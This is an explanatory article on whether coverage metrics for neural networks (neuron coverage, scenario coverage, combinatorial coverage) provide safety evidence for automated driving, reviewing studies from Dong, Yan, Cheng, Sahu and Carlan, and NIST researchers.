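The tunnel project examined a layer of its detector with 255 outputs and 129,540 cells. A set of 40 images filled 32,893 cells (25.4%), and a set of 509 images filled 33,149 (25.6%). A single image would have filled 32,385, or exactly 25%. These counts imply that only two of the 255 neurons switched between on and off in the smaller set, and only three in the larger one. The team took the coverage and the activation patterns together as a sign that very few neurons were active, and again recommended pruning. The coverage figure alone could not have shown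 that few neurons were active, because a neuron that is always on affects it in the same way as one that is always off.

The score therefore depends on the network as well as the test set. In the medical project, it nearly doubled and then fell by almost half as training changed the network. In the tunnel project, a test set almost 13 times as large barely changed it. A low score may mean that the images are too similar or that the network leaves many neurons unused, and these problems require different responses. Neither team computed scenario coverage, so the two projects can't show how it compares.

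### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Sahu and colleagues used structural coverage to understand a network. To serve as safety evidence, coverage would need to be related to errors or robustness, and researchers began testing for such a relationship in 2019. That year, Li and colleagues reported that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide into cells. If so, testers should not expect to find them in any particular region of uncovered cells.

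Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) summarised that result in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* and also ran their own experiment. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each one with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They compared eight coverage measures with two kinds of robustness score. One of the robustness scores, CLEVER, estimates how far an attacker must alter an image to change its classification.

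Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER, between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was also weak and appeared in only one of the two image collections. Retraining did not improve robustness more when the added images raised coverage more. Dong and colleagues computed every network's coverage with the same standard test images, so the main comparison is between networks, not test sets. It shows that a network isn't more robust just because a given test set activates more of its neurons.

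Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the test sets by modifying two attack methods to also spread activation across more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold, using four thresholds. Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

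Part of this result may come from how the researchers raised coverage. They optimized the attack for two goals at once, and as they gave more weight to activating neurons, its average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, the use Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about, but weaker evidence about test sets collected for other reasons.

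Such test sets need to be the same size when compared, because adding almost any images raises coverage. Yan, Chen and colleagues demonstrate this in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The measure they use divides each neuron's range of outputs into 1,000 sections and counts how many the tests reach. With 5,000 images of digits, coverage was 61.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 65.9%, but adding 5,000 ordinary ones instead raised it to 68.8%. Earlier researchers had added adversarial images to a test set, seen coverage rise and concluded that the measure worked.

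Yan and colleagues therefore built test sets of 800 inputs each. In one experiment they varied the share of inputs the network got wrong, and in another the number of object classes in the set. The table gives the range of correlations for six image classifiers and four attack methods.

| Measure | Correlation with share of errors | Correlation with number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
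| Importance-driven coverage | −0.78 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.83 to 0.25 |

Importance-driven coverage counts combinations of output levels among the neurons that matter most for the network's decisions. Surprise coverage, a non-structural metric, measures how widely the test inputs vary in how much they differ from the training data, based on the network's internal response.

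Yan and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion than the earlier studies. They found that surprise coverage correlates with errors and neuron coverage with variety, so they recommend using the two together. They also found that structural coverage correlates with errors when a test set contains only a tenth of the classes, and suggest using it to generate tests from a few classes at a time. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, had reported an earlier, more negative version of the study that did not measure variety. They left the criteria of Sun and colleagues out of the main experiment because these take too long to compute.

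Surprise coverage correlates less strongly with errors when the researchers filter out the most surprising inputs, some of which may be irrelevant to the network's task. Neuron coverage is more useful as a sign of variety when a test set has no class labels, because an engineer can count the classes directly if it has them.

### Properties that a coverage measure should have

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tried to design a better structural measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), which does not use thresholds or on/off states. It measures how widely the outputs of each layer's neurons vary, individually and together, and adds up the results across all layers.

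Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Coverage should be monotonic, meaning that adding a test never lowers it, and it should not depend on the order of the tests. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

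Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the value only when a test increases it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the final value is 62.5, but if those two come last, they are ignored and the value stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell how much testing remains.

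Unlike NLC, scenario coverage and the k-activation metric never fall as inputs are added and don't depend on the order of the inputs. No later input can empty a filled cell, and the maximum is 100%. The same is true of weighted scenario coverage, as long as the engineer doesn't change the conditions, weights or constraints. The activation pattern metric doesn't depend on order either, but it can fall. In the example with 20 images, one more outlier would raise it from 15% to 19%, while ten more typical images would lower it from 15% to 10%. This is acceptable because the metric measures the share of outliers, not progress in testing. Ordinary neuron coverage also never falls and doesn't depend on order, so these two properties alone don't make a measure useful.

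Kim and colleagues also question whether coverage should correlate with errors. In ordinary software, a single test that reveals a fault usually covers less of the program than a full set of tests that all pass. By that standard, neuron coverage can still be a measure of breadth despite its weak correlations with errors, but those weak correlations are a reason not to treat a high value as a sign that the tests would have exposed the network's faults.

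None of these experiments measured Cheng's k-activation metric. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only the activation of single neurons, and most of the measures that Dong and colleagues tested are also based on single neurons. The measure most similar to the pair metric is importance-driven coverage, which is also based on combinations of neurons within a layer. It had no consistent relationship with errors, but its correlation with the number of classes was positive in all 24 combinations of classifier and attack. If the pair metric behaves similarly, it is a better indicator of completeness than of correctness, the two attributes that Cheng and colleagues assigned to it.

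## Judging what full scenario coverage says about safety

Distance driven is a poor measure of how varied a data set is, because a car can drive a long way through the same few situations. Cheng and colleagues made this case for scenario coverage when they presented their toolbox. Their example uses six photographs of one place on the A9 motorway near Munich and five conditions: weather, day or night, inner or outer lane, road shape, and a dry or wet surface. The photographs fill 32 of the 57 cells for pairs of conditions (56%). Unlike a count of kilometres, the toolbox can also suggest a scenario to add. It proposes a cloudy night in the inner lane, on a dry right-hand bend, which would fill seven more cells.

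Large public data sets have gaps too. Gladisch and colleagues examined Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. It has no detailed labels for driving conditions, so they used the presence or absence of 34 labelled features, such as buses and bridges. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of the 2,244 possible pairings of these values, although 13 well-chosen combinations would cover them all. The validation images showed no tunnels, so a developer who relied on them could not have noticed that a network performed poorly in tunnels.

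But not every gap is worth filling. Three of the Cityscapes labels have the same value in every training image. One marks the camera car, which is always visible. These three labels account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs.

Another advantage of scenario coverage is that testers can realistically reach 100%, as long as the constraints remove every impossible cell. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, cite this as a requirement for a coverage measure, along with the requirement that it be a percentage. Distance driven meets neither requirement because it has no upper limit.

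### One branch of a safety argument

Cheng and colleagues never proposed coverage as sufficient evidence by itself. They drew the toolbox's safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format for safety cases. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, on the assumption that the software and hardware have no faults. Below it, the argument divides into four phases:

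| Phase | What the engineer must show | Evidence from the toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are correct, and the data cover all operating scenarios | Scenario coverage and generated scenarios, for the second goal only |
| Training and validation | The network is right often enough, including in each scenario, and engineers understand its decisions | Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity, for understanding |
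| Testing and generalisation | The network withstands known disturbances and meets its specification | Perturbation loss and mathematical proof |
| Operation | The system warns when nothing similar in the training data supports a decision | A monitor of neuron activation patterns |

Some branches of the tree have their own assumptions. The proofs require someone to write the relevant knowledge about driving as a formal specification, and the two metrics for understanding apply only to object detection in images. Cheng and colleagues also note that the tree may be incomplete. Full scenario coverage supports only one goal in one of the four phases, and that support depends on the chosen conditions and on k.

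### What a full score leaves untested

Because scenario coverage depends only on the labels, a network that misses every pedestrian in a data set gets the same score as one that finds them all. Reporting accuracy for each scenario as well would address this, but it takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a scenario is below 1%, an engineer needs about 300 independent images of that scenario without a single error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. In the motorway example, weather and road shape have nine combinations, and each image belongs to only one of them. The engineer would therefore need at least 2,700 images, whereas full coverage requires only one image of each combination.

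In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) object that a single image can satisfy the metric even for a critical scenario. Weights can require more images but don't account for variety, so ten consecutive frames from one video would meet a requirement for ten images of rain. Sahu and Carlan suggest checking each scenario's share of the data and rebalancing it where necessary.

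Full coverage of pairs can also miss a dangerous combination of three conditions. Suppose the conditions are rain, darkness and a bend in the road, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 fill all 12 cells for pairs but don't include 111, so a network that fails only on rainy bends at night would pass all four. Setting k = 3 requires all eight combinations, including 111, but it takes more tests and may still miss combinations of four or more conditions.

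The most serious gap comes from conditions that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan trained a network to mark railway tracks in images from RailSem19, a public data set. The test images filled 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%, but the weather labels covered only sun, rain and cloud. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score for how well the areas it marked overlapped with the correct ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The size of the drop may not carry over to a real train, because the fog was artificial and the network was fairly small. But the example shows that a network can do poorly in ordinary weather even when its test coverage is nearly complete.

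Adding fog to the list fixes the omission but lowers the coverage score. In the earlier example with weather, road surface and road shape, fog would be a fourth kind of weather and add five cells to the original 21. A data set that covered all 21 but had no fog would drop to 21/26, or 81%.

### Believed equivalence

Cheng turned this kind of revision into a formal method three years after proposing the metric. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) starts from the fact that road tests keep producing situations engineers had not considered. Each discovery helps improve the system but undermines earlier claims that testing was complete.

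The 2018 toolbox groups all images with the same value for every condition into one equivalence class. Cheng and Yan treat this equivalence as a belief that holds as long as any two tests in the same class get the same result from an evaluation function that the engineer chooses. For a vehicle detector, the function might record whether each answer was right.

The definition requires results to agree but not to be correct, so a detector that misses every vehicle at night can satisfy it. A class with only one test always satisfies it, because there is no second result to compare. Even a data set with one image of every scenario would therefore not test the experts' belief.

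Their main example is a network that detects vehicles ahead. A road test produces a picture of a white truck in heavy snow, and the network misses it, although it has found the vehicles in all the other pictures in that class. Cheng and Yan give the engineer two options:

- **Fix the function.** If the network is at fault, the engineer modifies it until the new picture gets the same result as the others.
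- **Split the class.** If the network is implemented correctly, the class was too broad. The engineer can add a condition for snow, and can divide the value "vehicle ahead" into white vehicles and others.

Splitting the class makes the records consistent again, but the network still can't detect the truck. The safety case then needs another way to address the danger, such as a rule that the car does not drive itself in heavy snow.

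A split can also bring coverage below 100%. In the example with rain, darkness and a bend, suppose a snowy picture of a dark bend contradicts test 011. Adding snow as a fourth condition raises the number of cells from 12 to 24. The four original tests fill 18 of them and the snowy picture fills three more, so coverage falls to 21/24, or 87.5%. One more snowy picture, of a straight road in the rain by day, restores full coverage.

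Cheng and Yan show that the number of extra tests after a split is at most C(m, k − 1) · Sᵏ, where m is the number of conditions and S is the largest number of values any condition has. As m grows, this limit rises more slowly than the limit for building a test set from scratch, because every missing cell contains the new value. The limit is very loose. For 20 conditions with three values each and k = 2, it is 180 extra tests, but two well-chosen tests are enough if the engineer adds a single yes-or-no condition and can combine the values freely. The limit covers only one split, and any of the new tests may reveal another contradiction.

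### How many classes two small networks needed

Cheng and Yan automated the process for networks whose inputs are numbers. Each input is a condition, and its values are intervals that initially span the whole range. When two tests in the same class produce different results, the program cuts an interval in two. To place the cut, it finds the earlier tests closest to the new one and moves the new input towards each of them in small steps until the result changes. The shortest distance moved determines the boundary. Cheng and Yan prove that a solver can find an optimal cut for a ReLU network if the evaluation function is linear, but the solver takes too long for large networks.

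They first tried the program on a lane-keeping network, which computes a steering angle from six inputs. They sorted the angles into five groups, from strong left to strong right, and used the group as the result. Two tests therefore agreed if the network steered similarly in both, whether or not it steered correctly. The table shows the number of intervals for each input and, in the last row, their product, which is the number of classes.

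| Input | After 1,000 tests | After 1,000 tests, inputs searched in reverse order | After 80,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways velocity | 28 | 1 | 41 |
| Turning rate | 14 | 3 | 22 |
| Distance from lane centre | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Angle to the lane | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Previous steering angle | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Measured disturbance | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Classes** | **50,960** | **15,552** | **11,689,920** |

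The 80,000 tests reached at most 0.7% of the nearly 11.7 million classes. The classes depend on the program as well as the network. The program looks for a possible cut in one input after another, so inputs early in the order receive more cuts. Reversing the order reduced the number of classes after 1,000 tests by more than two-thirds.

New cuts became rare after about 40,000 tests. Cheng and Yan attribute this to the growing number of new tests that agree with earlier ones. Some of this agreement may be automatic, since a test that falls into an empty class has no earlier tests to contradict.

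The other network controls a car's acceleration behind another vehicle. After 10,000 tests, the program had divided the car's own speed into 307 intervals, the distance to the vehicle ahead into 70 and the relative speed into five. This makes 107,450 classes, of which the tests can have reached at most about 9%. The tests could not have covered every pair of intervals either, because speed and distance alone have 21,490 combinations. Refinement can therefore remove one of scenario coverage's main advantages, a realistic chance of reaching 100%.

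### Whether missing combinations predict errors

Sahu and Carlan also complain that nobody has shown how data metrics such as scenario coverage help find or reduce a network's defects. The closest evidence comes from researchers at Virginia Tech, MITRE and the US standards institute NIST, who measure what share of the combinations in one data set is missing from another.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four conditions: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position on a map that another neural network produced by grouping similar images. They then separated the images whose pairs of values all occurred in the training data from those with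 at least one pair missing from it.

| Rotation | Accuracy if all pairs occurred in training | Accuracy if a pair was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Missing pairs were a useful warning at every rotation angle, but at 45 degrees the network still misread about half of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training. Rotation was not one of the conditions, and only the map reflected it. In initial experiments without the map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error.

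They present their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors on ordinary inputs. But Li and colleagues measured coverage inside networks, while the digit experiment supports coverage of data and offers little support for neuron coverage.

Filling gaps in coverage may not improve a network. In Cody and colleagues' study, further training only on images with missing pairs did not improve the network's accuracy at 60, 75 or 90 degrees. They suggest that these images may be unusual cases from which a network learns little about typical ones.

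*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) extended the work to six small data sets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. Cody and Freeman measured how many combinations from the training data were missing from the correctly classified test examples, and how many from the misclassified ones. The two figures differed in almost every case, and they take this as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

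However, the groups differed greatly in size. The cancer data have about 114 test examples in each run, so a classifier that is 90% accurate gets about 103 right and only about 11 wrong. Eleven examples contain fewer combinations than 103 do, whatever the cause of the errors. The difference in group size could also explain why the gap in combinations tended to be larger for more accurate classifiers.

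A more direct approach is to remove a combination from the training data and measure the effect. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, a short paper by Lanus and Freeman from May 2025, describes such a study of satellite images of aircraft. For each combination, the researchers trained a new network on data that excluded it, then compared the network's performance on test images with and without that combination. Image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. The season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the camera's maximum tilt affected neither.

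This method gives an engineer evidence about which conditions belong on the list, but it requires training a network for every combination. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage can mislead if the list omits important conditions or includes irrelevant ones. They add that early coverage measures record only whether a combination is present, although learning also depends on how often it occurs.

Missing combinations can thus indicate where a network is likely to fail, if the conditions matter to its task. None of these studies shows that a driving network tested on a data set with 100% coverage is safer than one tested on a data set with 80%.

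### From coverage to a statistical guarantee

Interest in measuring the data has nevertheless grown. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, a project page updated in July 2025, calls structural and statistical coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many challenges of autonomous systems. NIST and Virginia Tech are developing tools to measure coverage of the operating environment instead.

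De Gelder and colleagues also use coverage in the safety case as evidence that testing has addressed the relevant operating conditions. But they list it as one of six kinds of scenario metric and conclude that no single metric is enough. The others include criticality (how dangerous a scenario is) and exposure (how often it occurs). They call for more validation of the metrics with real-world data.

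Standards leave much of this to the engineer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a network performs poorly in fog. According to Sahu and Carlan, it requires data sets to be good approximations of the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. Similarly, Cheng and Yan say that ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 report on automated driving, recommends equivalence classes to limit testing but does not define them mathematically.

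By 2023, Cheng and several co-authors were aiming for a different kind of evidence. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that safety for complex AI systems is a matter of probability. The guarantee they consider achievable has this form:

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer in operation, and ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, an engineer could be more than 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%.

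Such a guarantee requires knowing how often each situation occurs, which scenario coverage does not measure. Suppose a network fails on 10% of rainy images and makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 0.1% where rain makes up 1% of driving and 3% where rain makes up 30%, but its test set has the same coverage in both places.

Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a network to earn this guarantee alone, because its failures are too easy to find. They propose pairing it with a monitor, which works as follows:

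1. Record the network's internal features for known inputs, and group similar ones into "boxes".
2. Mark each box as good or bad, depending on whether the network's answers there were right.
3. In operation, accept an answer if the new input falls into a good box, and reject it if the input falls into a bad one.
4. Use the known inputs to estimate the error rate in each box and the chance that a future input will fall into any of the boxes.

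A monitor that rejected every input would be perfectly safe but useless, so the boxes must cover enough of normal driving. The estimates also hold only while the inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to make them. Bensalem and colleagues left the mathematics for combining the two estimates to future work.

Cheng has continued to study such checks. The University of Oldenburg's *Publication* page lists papers from 2025 by his group on detecting inputs that differ from an object detector's training data and on monitoring generative AI for fairness while it runs.
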